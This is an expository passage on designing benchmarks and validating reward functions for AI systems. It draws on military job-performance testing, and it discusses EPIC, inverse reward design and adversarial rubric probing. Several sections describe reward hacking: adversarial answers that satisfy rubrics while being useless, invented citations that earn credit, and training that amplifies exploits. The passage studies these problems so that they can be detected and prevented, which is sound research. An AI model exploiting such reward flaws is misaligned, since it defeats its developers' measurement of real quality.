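| 7. Weights | Decides how much each result counts | Expert judgment |
| 8. Exclusions | Records what the test leaves out, and why | Hands-on job tests |
| 9. Pilot | Tries the test on good and bad work | Test construction |

Writing the criteria first matters mainly because a designer who starts with the scoring rules will tend to define the task as whatever those rules can check.

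### From a claim to a list of outcomes

How much a benchmark has to cover depends on the claim its score is meant to support. "This agent can run a shop's refund desk" needs evidence about privacy, fraud and angry customers, while "this agent applies a written refund policy correctly" needs much less. If the designers publish the claim in advance, readers can notice when someone later uses the score to support a broader one.

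Job analysis is the systematic study of what a job consists of. *Analyzing Jobs for Performance Measurement* (2001) describes it as the source of the building blocks for criteria. Analysts watch people work, try some of the tasks themselves, and interview or survey workers and supervisors. One such survey, the Air Force's questionnaire for jet engine mechanics, had 559 questions about tasks, according to the National Research Council.

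Sanchez and Levine (2001), in *The analysis of work in the twentieth and twentyfirst centuries*, consider it integral to the analysis of work to identify the human attributes that tasks require, though some analysts stop at the tasks. An extra reason to identify the required attributes for AI systems is that a system may lack an ability that no employer would think to list. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, point out that descriptions of human work concentrate on what distinguishes one adult from another and take basic abilities for granted.

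Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how much basic cognitive capabilities mattered to their work. They asked about the work rather than AI because employees know what their own jobs require, whereas their forecasts about AI are unreliable and soon go out of date. The answers give only the relative importance of each capability, not how much of it is enough. Prunty and colleagues say that the results can't replace a pilot.

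Observation and surveys are poor at finding rare failures because some critical tasks come up only occasionally or in a crisis. To find these failures, analysts can use the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan set out in 1954. They ask people who know the work to describe particular occasions when someone's action clearly helped or harmed the result. Refund clerks asked to list their duties may not mention privacy, but one may well remember a colleague who read out one customer's address to another. The designer can turn such stories into lists of required and forbidden outcomes. The technique can't recover harm that nobody noticed, and people probably remember dramatic failures better than dull ones.

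### Deciding what would count as evidence

Once designers have written down the outcomes, they have to decide what observations would show each one. This is the central idea of evidence-centered design, which Robert Mislevy and colleagues developed for educational tests. Designers begin with a claim about the test-taker, ask what behavior would support it, and only then look for tasks that would bring out that behavior.

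*ECBD* (2024) adapts this method into a framework for language model benchmarks, dividing their design into five modules. It also applies the framework to BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM. The designers of these benchmarks had described their choices, such as the dataset or the metric, more than they justified them, and had rarely given evidence of validity. *ECBD* does not test whether the framework helps people who build or use benchmarks, and leaves that to future studies.

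Hua and colleagues differ slightly from evidence-centered design, in which a piece of work matters for what it shows about the test-taker. They define the required work by what the next person or system needs from it. A correct figure without a source may be good evidence that the agent can calculate, but a reviewer who can't trace the figure can't check it.

Their one-page record of a benchmark has four fields, and designers can fill it in before they write any tests. For the refund agent with its original score, the record might look like this:

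| Field | Question | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | Which work does the benchmark represent? | Deciding refund requests and recording the decisions |
| Tested setting | Under what conditions does the agent work? | It has the order records and the refund policy, works without a supervisor, and starts from a customer's message |
| Required work product | What must the work leave for the next person or system? | A correct refund entry, a reply to the customer, and no disclosure of anyone else's data |
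| Evaluated result | Which part of this does the score check? | The decision (and also the length of the reply, which nobody required) |

Comparing the last two rows reveals both faults before any agent is run. The tested setting also needs care. Hua and colleagues note that writing a review from a prepared file differs from finding the documents in a whole archive, because whoever prepared the file has already selected the evidence.

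The record's usefulness depends on what people write in the third field. If nobody thinks of data protection when filling it in, the two rows will match and the benchmark will look complete. Hua and colleagues intend the record for design as well as reporting, but all three benchmarks they analyze with it already existed.

### How the US military built its job tests

The military's hands-on tests came from the Job Performance Measurement Project of the 1980s, which followed most of these steps on a large scale. The National Research Council calls the project highly unusual because it applied test construction methods to the criterion itself.

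The services began with all the tasks in a job, narrowed the list to the essential ones, removed those they could not test, and turned a sample of the rest into test items. For the basic infantry job, the Marine Corps' training standards already listed the tasks in 13 duty areas, such as land navigation and the grenade launcher. Researchers divided the five grenade launcher tasks into 12 subtasks and divided those into single steps that an examiner could watch.

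The researchers had about four hours to test each Marine on the basic infantry tasks. They allowed 10 to 30 minutes for each duty area, with more time for the areas that experts rated as more important. Educational testers call a plan like this a blueprint. Within each duty area, the researchers drew subtasks at random until the allotted time was filled, and subtasks that involved more kinds of behavior were more likely to be drawn. Testing all of one area, tactical measures, would have taken 368 minutes, about two thirds of it for digging a fighting hole. The researchers did not consider that a good use of the time.

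Leaving out the digging probably did little harm, but other exclusions were more serious. Every service except the Marine Corps dropped live fire because of the danger or the cost. The National Research Council gives the example of a grenade launcher test that covers everything except how accurately the soldier can fire a grenade. It accepts that some such omissions are necessary, but says designers must document them clearly and caution users about how far the scores represent job performance. Without that record, users can't tell whether an omission was deliberate.

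The Council was also uneasy about how the project defined the jobs. The services had looked for tasks that suited hands-on testing, so the test format had influenced what counted as the job. Experts on the same job also disagreed considerably about which tasks mattered, partly because each knew some parts of it better than others. The Council concluded that the essence of a job is in some sense "a negotiated essence". A benchmark designer who consults only one expert avoids this disagreement, but the benchmark will then reflect that expert's view of the job.

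### Should experts or chance select the tasks?

Navy researchers started with 500 tasks for radiomen, the Navy's radio operators. They reduced these to 124 by deleting, merging and rewording tasks, then used survey ratings and expert judgment to choose 22. The National Research Council compared the 22 with all 124. On average, 60 percent of radiomen had performed each chosen task, compared with 36 percent for the full 124. This difference is about five standard errors, so a random sample of 22 tasks would almost never differ this much. The chosen tasks' average importance was only slightly higher, at 3.54 compared with 3.42.

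The experts chose frequent tasks because they wanted a test that resembled the job. If a shop's staff chose benchmark tasks the same way, they would probably collect routine refund requests and too few of the unusual ones, which are more likely to cause trouble.

The Council preferred to divide the tasks into groups and sample randomly within each, because the results then apply to the whole job with a known margin of error. Lammlein, Peterson and Rosse (1988), in *Test of a Probabilistic Sampling Critical Task Selection Model for Performance Testing*, tried random sampling on the 124 radioman tasks. Job experts chose a weighting system that made some tasks more likely to be selected than others. The procedure then called for 150 random samples. The experts could reject up to 10 percent of these before a final sample was picked at random.

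The experts found the samples unacceptable because they did not accurately reflect the job of a first-term radioman. Chance also had a considerable influence on which tasks were selected, as expected with small samples. If all 124 tasks were equally likely to be selected, two samples of 15 would share about 1.8 tasks on average (15 × 15/124).

The experts' opinion is fairly weak evidence against random sampling, since experts had also produced the earlier sample that overrepresented frequent tasks. The influence of luck is a stronger objection. Lammlein and colleagues also doubt that the tasks in most jobs are similar enough to sample as a single population.

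AI benchmarks can avoid part of this problem because an agent can attempt hundreds of tasks, while a sailor had time for about 15. A designer can therefore divide the tasks into many small groups and sample randomly from each. A template helps define the groups. The National Research Council reproduces one by the psychologist Robert Guion for electronics repair, with blanks for the product, the diagnostic data, the conditions, the faulty part and the scoring method. A template for refund requests could have blanks for the product, the customer's history and the relevant clause of the policy. With 10 products, 5 kinds of history and 8 clauses, it would give 400 combinations to sample from.

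Benchmark builders still need to deliberately select cases in which a forbidden outcome could occur. If one refund request in 1,000 gives the agent an opportunity to reveal another customer's data, a random sample of 200 requests has an 82 percent chance of containing no such request.

### Writing rules and setting weights

The military tests scored each step as "go" or "no go". To inspect a grenade launcher, for example, the Marine had to put the launcher on safe, slide the barrel forward and check for ammunition. Examiners required the exact sequence only on tasks where changing it could do harm. Someone who read pressure gauges in the wrong order, for instance, could reach a wrong conclusion. The same principle would rule out many of the software tests that reject a working solution because it uses a different name or method.

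Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for each criterion in *JobBench*, a benchmark of 130 professional tasks from 35 occupations. A grader must be able to judge the criterion without other context, and it must have a clear pass or fail. It must also refer to something the grader can verify or recalculate, and leave no room for two graders to reasonably disagree about what it covers. Li and colleagues found that ambiguity was the key reason AI judges disagreed about the same answer.

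These four conditions mostly improve reliability. A criterion that requires a reply of at least 200 words meets all of them, so a designer also needs the list of outcomes to decide whether a criterion belongs in the score.

Weights are the next decision. The Marine Corps calculated a rifleman's total score as

total = 0.60 × core + 0.25 × live fire + 0.15 × supplementary tasks.

The core covered 12 duty areas, live fire meant shooting a rifle, and the supplementary tasks were more advanced versions of two core tasks. Experts set the weights by how important they thought each task was to the job.

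The formal weights don't show how much each task influences the total. Land navigation had 3 of the 22.5 units of weight in the core, or about 8 percent of the total if the task scores use the same scale. Live fire had 25 percent. But the National Research Council reports that their correlations with the total were almost the same, at 0.64 and 0.66. One reason is that land navigation scores were more consistent when Marines repeated the test (a reliability of 0.73, compared with 0.45 for live fire). Designers should therefore use the pilot to check how much each part contributes to the total.

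The weights also affect how well the entry tests appear to predict performance. Land navigation scores correlated at 0.51 with the aptitude score that the Marines used to assign recruits to infantry jobs, while live fire scores correlated at 0.13. Giving live fire more weight would make the aptitude score look like a worse predictor of a rifleman's performance, even though neither the aptitude tests nor the riflemen had changed. The Council says that someone must judge whether the total measures what the service needs, but it does not recommend other weights.

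The Marine Corps studied weighting schemes for combining live fire with other infantry tasks and concluded that the schemes added too little reliability or validity to justify the complication. Weights tend to matter little when people who do well on one part also do well on the others. They may matter more for AI systems, because developers who train on a score can focus on whichever part earns the most points.

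### Can strengths make up for failures?

A weighted sum lets a strength offset a failure. Suppose a rifleman scores 80 on the core and supplementary tasks but only 40 on live fire, which counts for a quarter of the total. His total is 70, which beats another rifleman who scores 68 on everything. If every rifleman must be able to shoot, this ranking is wrong. A minimum of 60 on each part would fail the first man and pass the second.

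The National Research Council calls a weighted sum a compensatory model and a rule that sets a minimum for every part a noncompensatory model. A hybrid model allows limited trade-offs. In the Council's example, a tank crewman must be good at either the radio or navigation, and also at either driving or the cannon, so excellent driving and shooting can't make up for failing at both radio and navigation.

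HealthBench scores answers with a weighted sum. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each medical conversation, so the criteria can reflect what a particular patient needs to hear. They gave positive points to things a good answer should include and negative points to things it should avoid. An answer's score is its total points divided by the positive points available. Negative points are a natural way to express a forbidden outcome, but enough useful statements can still outweigh a dangerous one.

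JobBench groups its criteria into chains that follow the reasoning an expert would use to defend a conclusion. The score uses the same formula as a rubric reward, except that each weight belongs to a whole chain, and an answer earns it only by meeting every criterion in the chain. An agent that reports the right fact but reaches it through a wrong inference gets nothing for that chain. It can still make up for a failed chain with points from another, so JobBench is what the Council calls a hybrid.

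Pass-all rules lower scores and make them more sensitive to grading errors. An agent that meets each of five criteria 90 percent of the time, independently, would average 90 percent under equal weights but pass all five only 59 percent of the time. If the judge wrongly fails 3 percent of the criteria that an answer meets, about 14 percent of perfect answers would lose credit for all five. Pass-all rules make most sense when a result with one part missing is worthless or harmful. A report with four correct figures and one missing may still save someone a lot of work, and a score of zero would hide its value.

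### Criteria for the refund agent

The shop might claim that the agent can handle its written refund requests without supervision. So far the shop has wanted only correct decisions and data protection, but interviews with staff would probably add other outcomes. The table includes three likely additions, with illustrative points.

| Outcome | Evidence | Effect on the task's score |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is correct | The entry in a test database matches the decision that two experienced clerks agreed on | 6 points |
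| The customer learns the decision and the reason | The reply gives both, in any wording | 2 points |
| A person handles requests that the policy doesn't cover | The agent asks for help with those requests and no others | 2 points |
| No other customer's data gets out | No message contains an address or card number from another customer's record | Score becomes 0 if it does |
| No other customer's record changes | A comparison of the database before and after shows only the right entry | Score becomes 0 if one does |

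The table does not include reply length, although the designers could record it to check whether the judge favors long replies. They would also list what they exclude, such as phone calls and suspected fraud. The long reply that gives a correct decision but reveals another customer's address now scores 0. The two-sentence reply that reveals no one's data scores 10 if it includes the reason.

A pilot would reveal at least one fault in these criteria. An agent that does nothing gets 2 of the 10 points on every ordinary request, because it never asks for help when it shouldn't. The designers could fix this by awarding those 2 points only when the decision is also correct.

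Setting a single task's score to zero is also a weak penalty, because an agent that reveals an address in one task out of 100 and does everything else perfectly still averages 99 percent. The shop should report the number of leaks separately or limit the number allowed across the whole benchmark. Even if the agent leaks nothing in 300 tasks where it could have leaked an address, its true leak rate could be as high as about 1 percent, at a 95 percent confidence level.

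JobBench's pilot had three stages. An AI agent checked each task and its criteria for consistency, human annotators reviewed them, and then several agents attempted the task repeatedly. Li and colleagues kept a task only if these attempts, taken together, passed more than 90 percent of its rubrics. About 71 percent of the candidate tasks passed all three stages.

Repeated attempts are a good way to find criteria that are impossible to meet. But designers who rely on them may also remove a sound task that current agents can't yet do, and they won't learn whether bad work fails. The refund agent's designers should therefore also grade replies with deliberate faults, such as a correct decision with the wrong reason or a helpful message that includes someone else's card number.

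### How often do designers follow these steps?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts recorded how each benchmark's designers had defined, sampled and scored what they wanted to measure:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they measured | 78.2% |
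| Chose items at least partly to cover a defined range of tasks | 55.2% |
| Used random sampling for at least some items | 17.1% |
| Used convenience sampling for part of their items | 27.0% |
| Used only convenience sampling | 12.3% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Offered evidence of validity | 53.4% |

Designers were thus better at defining their subject than at sampling it. About 39 percent relied at least partly on items that were easy to obtain. The high figure for definitions is less reassuring than it looks, because 47.8 percent of the definitions concerned something with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. The category for evidence of validity is also broad, since it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design better captured what users want.

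The percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers separately coded 46 of the papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review's coverage also ends before most of the recent benchmarks for agents appeared, and their designers may do better or worse.

Bean and colleagues turn their findings into checklists, but they counted practices and did not test whether benchmarks that follow the checklists better predict performance in use. The military project provides some indirect evidence that a careful procedure matters. In nine Army jobs, ratings of soldiers' performance correlated only 0.18 to 0.28 with the hands-on scores, while written tests of job knowledge correlated 0.35 to 0.57. The choice of criterion therefore had a large effect on which soldiers looked competent. This doesn't prove that the hands-on scores were closer to the ultimate criterion.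 The National Research Council notes that ratings may reflect effort, leadership and discipline, which the hands-on tests did not measure.

Researchers have tested sampling and weighting most directly, and neither the Navy's random samples nor the Marine Corps's weighting schemes brought a clear improvement. A pilot can show that particular criteria are broken, which is useful even without evidence about later performance. The case for stating a claim, collecting incidents, matching evidence to outcomes and recording exclusions rests mainly on argument. To test the procedure directly, two teams could build benchmarks for the same job, with only one team following the procedure, and researchers could then compare how well each benchmark predicts the agents' later work.

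## How can a reward be checked before training begins?

A benchmark's designers can judge how much a fault matters by looking at the outputs of existing systems. This is less reliable for a reward, because training makes highly rewarded outputs more common, including ones that were rare at the start. For example, *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 1,204 medical prompts, with eight answers per prompt on each of eight passes through the data, or about 77,000 answers in total. If one answer in 1,000 receives undeserved credit, the average score on a benchmark barely changes. But a training run of this size would produce about 77 such answers even at the original rate, and each one could make the next more likely.

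Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, draw a similar contrast for mistakes in applying a rubric. On a fixed set of answers, they argue, such mistakes only add noise, but in training any systematic mistake becomes an incentive. (This is a little generous to benchmarks, since a systematic mistake can also reverse a ranking.)

### Comparing rankings of sample outcomes

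Most people would struggle to score a car journey, but they can often say which of two journeys is better. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, use such judgments to test rewards for self-driving cars. Without training a policy, the tester picks two outcomes that nearly everyone would rank the same way, calculates the total reward for each, and checks whether the better outcome has the higher total.

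Knox and colleagues compared the total reward a car would get for staying parked with the total it would get for driving well until it crashed halfway to its destination. They could calculate both totals for nine published rewards, and seven of them gave the crash the higher total.

The other two rewards had the right order but failed a stricter test. Knox and colleagues added a successful journey and calculated how risky driving must be before it is only as good as staying parked. If p is the probability of success and G is the total reward, that point satisfies

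G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Suppose a successful 10 km trip earns 100 points, staying parked earns 0, and crashing halfway loses 50. Driving and parking then have the same expected reward when p, the probability of a successful trip, is one third. That means two crashes for every successful trip, or one crash every 10 km. The reward ranks the three outcomes correctly, but it still favors driving over parking for any car that crashes less often than that. To require a million kilometers between crashes, the designer would have to set the crash penalty at about 10 million points.

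Even the strictest of the nine rewards favored driving over parking for a car that, by a rough estimate, crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, so real-world safety is the wrong standard for it. The others may have had small crash penalties because a system penalized too heavily early in training can learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest putting the full penalty in the true reward and starting training with a smaller, temporary penalty that gradually rises to it.

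They also read the rewards to look for both kinds of fault, although they don't use the terms deficiency and contamination. In 13 of 19 papers, the reward function clearly rewarded ways of driving, such as staying near the center of the lane or not changing lanes, instead of results. These are contaminants, since a car sometimes has to change lanes to avoid a pedestrian. Their example of a missing attribute is passenger comfort. A car rewarded for progress but not comfort may learn to accelerate and brake harshly.

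Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and length of training that the team used. A fault that didn't appear in shorter runs could still appear in a longer one, which is a good reason to examine the reward separately from any policy.

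*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns many such comparisons into one number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula as

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs of outcomes that people and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only in people's judgment. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

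The table applies it to four replies by the refund agent. The shop and the original score both give one point for a correct decision, but the shop gives its other point for protecting data and the original score for length.

| Reply | Value to the shop | Original score | Score without length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short, reveals nothing | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, long, reveals an address | 1 | 2 | 1 |
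| Wrong, short, reveals nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, long, reveals an address | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coefficient | | 0 | 0.67 |

The check works here because the sample includes replies that reveal an address. If it contained only the two replies that don't, the original score would get a perfect 1. The coefficient also counts every pair equally, whether the outcomes differ by a slightly clumsy sentence or by a car crash. Knox and colleagues note that a single reversed pair proves that a reward has a flaw, but it is evidence of a serious flaw only if people strongly prefer one of the outcomes.

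### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A few sample outcomes cover little of what a policy might do. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2021) instead compares two rewards over a broad sample of situations and actions. Its measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), ignores differences that can't affect which policy is best.

Doubling every reward is one such difference. Another is potential shaping, which gives each situation s a value Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For example, a car might gain points as it gets closer to its destination and lose them as it moves away. Over an endless run, these additions cancel out except for an amount that depends on the starting point, so no policy can gain from going in circles. The extra reward in the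 boat race did not cancel out in this way.

EPIC first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The letter a stands for the action, capital letters stand for random situations and actions, and E is the average over them. The idea is to estimate what a reward pays on average from a given situation and remove it. Two rewards that differ only by potential shaping then have the same standard form. EPIC next calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and converts it into a distance:

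D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Each of the refund agent's replies is a single step, so shaping hardly matters. If decisions, data protection and length vary independently and equally across replies, the correlations are the same as those for comparing agents. The original score is then at a distance of 0.50 from what the shop values. Removing only the contamination reduces the distance to 0.38, and removing only the deficiency reduces it to 0.30.

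Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two rewards limits how much a developer can lose by training on one when the other is correct. The limit may be too loose to help if the sample rarely includes the situations that the trained policy ends up in. The formula also combines situations drawn separately, so some of the resulting moves may be physically impossible, and a learned reward model can give almost any number for those.

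The main difficulty is that EPIC requires a second reward that already expresses what the designers want. Researchers can supply one in an artificial environment, but a company with such a reward would train on it. EPIC is more useful for measuring how far a revised reward has moved from an earlier version. Even then, two versions that both ignore data protection can have a distance of 0.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

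*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a reward leads to good behavior in the situations its designer had in mind, and that elsewhere it is only evidence of what the designer wants. The method does not use a second reward. In the paper's main example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target over grass and dirt but never considers lava, because none of the practice maps contains any. A robot that follows the reward exactly as written may drive straight across lava when it first encounters it.

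Their method treats the robot's true goal as uncertain. An intention under which lava is disastrous explains the designer's choice just as well as one under which lava is harmless, since lava made no difference on the practice maps. A robot that plans cautiously over both possibilities goes around the lava. Formally,

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(βV),

where V is how good the behavior produced by the written reward would be in the practice environment, judged by the intended reward. The number β represents how reliably the designer picks a good reward. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention.

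Suppose the refund agent's developers reward only correct decisions. They may care about nothing else, or they may also want to deduct 10 points for every leak, and at first the two intentions are equally likely. If the practice requests gave the agent no access to other customers' data, it had nothing to leak, so the reward fits both intentions equally well and they remain equally likely. An action that gains one point but leaks an address then has an expected value of 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4, so the agent should avoid it.

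The result changes if leaks were possible during practice. Suppose that the behavior under the written reward was 3 points worse than it would have been with the deduction for developers who care about leaks, and equally good for developers who don't. With a β of 1, developers choosing between the two rewards would leave out the deduction about 5 percent of the time if they cared and 50 percent if they didn't. The probability that they care falls to about 9 percent, and the expected value of the leak rises to about +0.13. The agent would therefore go ahead, even though the developers may have failed to notice the leaks.

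Inverse reward design therefore protects better against situations that designers never saw than against harm they overlooked in situations they did see. It also requires someone to include the right intention among the possibilities, and a very cautious agent may avoid harmless new situations as well as dangerous ones. The method mainly makes a reward safer to use rather than testing it. But developers could look for situations in which the plausible intentions would require different behavior, and decide what they want there before training.

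### Asking what a high-scoring answer lacks

Rubric-based training often uses a separate rubric for each of thousands of prompts, so people can't examine every one closely. Tkachenko and colleagues automate much of the work. Their pipeline has a language model draft five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's. It then adds criteria and removes misleading ones. Two of the steps for adding criteria deliberately look for gaps:

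- Completeness probing: a model writes an answer intended to satisfy every criterion. A reviewer model sees the task and the answer, but not the rubric, and lists what is missing. Another model turns the relevant omissions into new criteria.
- Negative probing: a model writes a deliberately weak answer whose flaws the rubric may overlook. The reviewer lists its defects, and those that the rubric doesn't already cover become criteria.

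In one task, a person in rural Nigeria asks whether the local anesthetic lidocaine is available in their village. Completeness probing added a criterion that the answer should tell the person not to delay urgent care while looking for the drug. Negative probing added a warning against untrained people buying and injecting it. The final step kept both additions.

To test the rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues had eight models answer each task and ranked the answers by the generated rubric and by one that experts had written. The table gives the average rank correlation over four benchmarks:

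| Stage | Agreement with experts' rubrics | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Selected draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Before the two probes | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| After negative probing | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| After completeness probing | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After removing criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| After a second round | 0.428 | 32.3 |

Negative probing produced the largest gain of any step in the first round, but the steps always ran in this order, and a different order might change how much each one gains. The final agreement is still modest. The best rival method reached 0.393.

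Training with the rubrics also produced a better model. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B once with their rubrics and once with the rival's, using the same settings. On 500 new HealthBench prompts, graded with physicians' rubrics, the first model scored 73.9 percent and the second 70.8 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference is 2.1 to 4.3 points, and the first model also scored higher under two other judge models. The interval covers variation between prompts but not between training runs. The experiment also compares two whole pipelines, and nobody trained a model on rubrics that lacked only the probes. The result therefore supports the rubrics as a whole, and the evidence for the probes themselves concerns only agreement with experts.

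The step that removes criteria may suit a benchmark better than a reward. It drops criteria that stronger models fail more often than weaker ones, or that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy. For a question about a friend whose throat is swelling after they ate peanuts, it removed a criterion against advice that could make the situation more dangerous. That criterion does little to rank answers if no current model gives such advice. I would still keep it in a reward because training can produce answers unlike any in the sample, though Tkachenko and colleagues reasonably say that nobody can list every conceivable failure.

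The same step can remove contaminants. In the peanut task, the pipeline had added a criterion against stating with certainty that the condition was anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. This criterion penalized a clear warning and favored a hedged one, and the physicians' rubric had no similar criterion. Adding criteria had lowered the agreement from 0.613 to 0.420, and removing this one and six others raised it to 0.925. Because only eight answers were ranked, small changes in their order can shift these figures a lot.

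### Searching for answers that score well but are worse

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, attack each rubric more directly:

1. A model writes a task and its rubric.
2. An adversary sees the rubric and writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible.
3. The same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric.
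4. A judge scores both. The rubric passes only if the honest answer leads by at least 0.20.
5. If it fails, a model revises the task and rubric, up to twice. A revision counts as an improvement only if a new attack does less well against the honest answer.

Repairing a reward during training can also mean adding individual criteria, each of which must score the honest answer higher than the exploit. The exploits also influence the instructions for writing later tasks and rubrics.

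One task concerns an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat who has had several falls. An answer gave the patient one point for age on a stroke-risk scale instead of two, and it recommended a reduced dose of a blood thinner without establishing that the patient qualified for it. The original rubric missed both errors. Dai and colleagues' system added criteria for them, and the reward for the trained model's answers to this task fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

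In the main run with a 9-billion-parameter model, the system revised 2,796 tasks before training on them. The revisions made the rubrics harder to exploit but did not guarantee that they were safe. The adversary's average lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01, and the share of tasks in which the honest answer led rose from 0.1 percent to 33 percent. The honest answer reached the required lead of 0.20 in only 22 percent of tasks. Dai and colleagues trained on the remaining tasks anyway, because the revisions had improved them and discarding them would have left less variety.

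The trained model improved too. Its scores on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks that physicians wrote, show how much came from the adversary:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.329 |
| Generated tasks and rubrics, fixed instructions | 0.424 |
| Instructions improve during training, no adversary | 0.506 |
| Instructions improve during training, with the adversary | 0.533 |

The whole method gained 10.9 points over training with fixed instructions, and the adversary accounts for 2.7 of them. The results have no margins of error, so the 2.7-point gain is fairly uncertain. Nearly all of the total gain came from writing tasks, such as discharge summaries, where the score rose from 0.199 to 0.590. Consultation and research tasks gained only half a point each. Dai and colleagues explain that when a document has a fixed form, a rubric can easily reward the form regardless of the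 content.

They also studied the faults that the models found during training. They collected cases in which the highest-scoring answer to a task lost a comparison made without the rubric to an answer that scored at least 0.15 lower. GPT-5.5 sorted 12,147 such cases from medical, financial, legal, scientific and consulting tasks. The last column is an interpretation in the terms of personnel psychology:

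| Category | Share | What went wrong | Closest fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed negatives | 33% | No criterion penalizes wrong or unsafe content | Deficiency |
| Ambiguous rubrics | 29% | Loose wording accepts a passing mention or rejects a valid paraphrase | Both |
| Incorrect pair | 17% | The lower-scoring answer wasn't really better | None |
| Faulty answer key | 14% | A criterion is wrong, outdated or allows only one of several valid choices | Contamination |
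| Fabricated citations | 6% | Invented evidence earns credit because the judge can't check it | Both |
| Missed positives | 1% | No criterion covers something the task requires | Deficiency |

In one missed negative, a report on entering a new market counted the whole market as the company's own revenue and recommended entering at once. It scored 0.68, while the better report scored 0.32, because the rubric's three criteria covered only the market-size arithmetic. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that generated rubrics put little weight on avoiding errors. In another case, the rubric gave credit for named studies with sample sizes, although no such trials exist on the question. An answer with invented studies scored 0.69, and one that reported the lack of trials scored 0.14.

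The 1 percent for missed positives counts only cases where one of the model's own answers is better than the top-scoring one, so rubrics may still often leave out required content. If every answer omits the same thing, comparing them won't reveal the gap. A reviewer that looks for missing content, as in completeness probing, is more likely to find it.

The 17 percent of incorrect pairs are a reason to be cautious about automatic repair. Dai and colleagues say that comparing answers without a rubric tends to favor longer or tidier ones and can't verify laws, thresholds or arithmetic. Repairing a rubric to match such a comparison may introduce a contaminant. They recommend verifying an apparent exploit before repairing anything.

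Most repairs also don't penalize wrong content directly. Of the 1,451 criteria the system added to rubrics during the main run, 81 percent reward a correct statement and 19 percent penalize an error. After the first repair in training, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases.

### Letting a program check definite values

Even when a criterion is sound, an answer can earn undeserved credit if the judge is too generous. Yu and colleagues reduce this risk for questions about images. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a position in the image, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model sees neither the correct value nor the image, so it is less able to fill in what the answer left out. A judge model, which also doesn't see the image, handles criteria that no program can check. An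 answer that fails an essential criterion receives a total reward of zero.

Yu and colleagues tested the scorer on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately bad ones. They compared it with a version that had no program:

| Test | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers: correct scoring | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| No final answer: undeserved credit | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Adversarial answer: undeserved credit | 18.0% | 21.2% |

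A developer who tested only ordinary answers would have seen no benefit from the program, because it helped only on the kinds of answer that training might discover. Even with the program, adversarial answers earned undeserved credit 18 percent of the time, so the scorer can still be exploited.

Models trained with the full method averaged 77.7 to 78.2 percent on 15 visual benchmarks, depending on the training data. Models rewarded only for a correct final answer averaged 76.4 to 77.4 percent. For both methods, Yu and colleagues reported the checkpoint that did best on these same benchmarks, which probably makes all the scores a little too high. The two methods also differ in several ways, including the use of rubrics, and Yu and colleagues did not train a model with only the program removed. The trained model improved, but the direct evidence for the program comes from the test of the scorer.

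Even a better verifier, such as this program, can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the models writing their rubrics may leave out some of the visual evidence or reasoning steps that a task needs.

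## Can criteria be settled in advance?

Writing criteria before a test or a training run assumes that designers know what they want before they see what a system does. There are four main reasons to doubt that they do: people often discover their standards while judging examples, no list covers every situation, a policy keeps changing during training, and a general-purpose system may have no single task for the criteria to describe.

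### People change their criteria while grading

For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine professionals build automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The model had to list up to three well-known people, companies or other named things from each of 100 tweets. The participants used EvalGen, a tool in which a language model suggests criteria and the user edits them. The user then grades some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match these grades. Each participant had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud while working.

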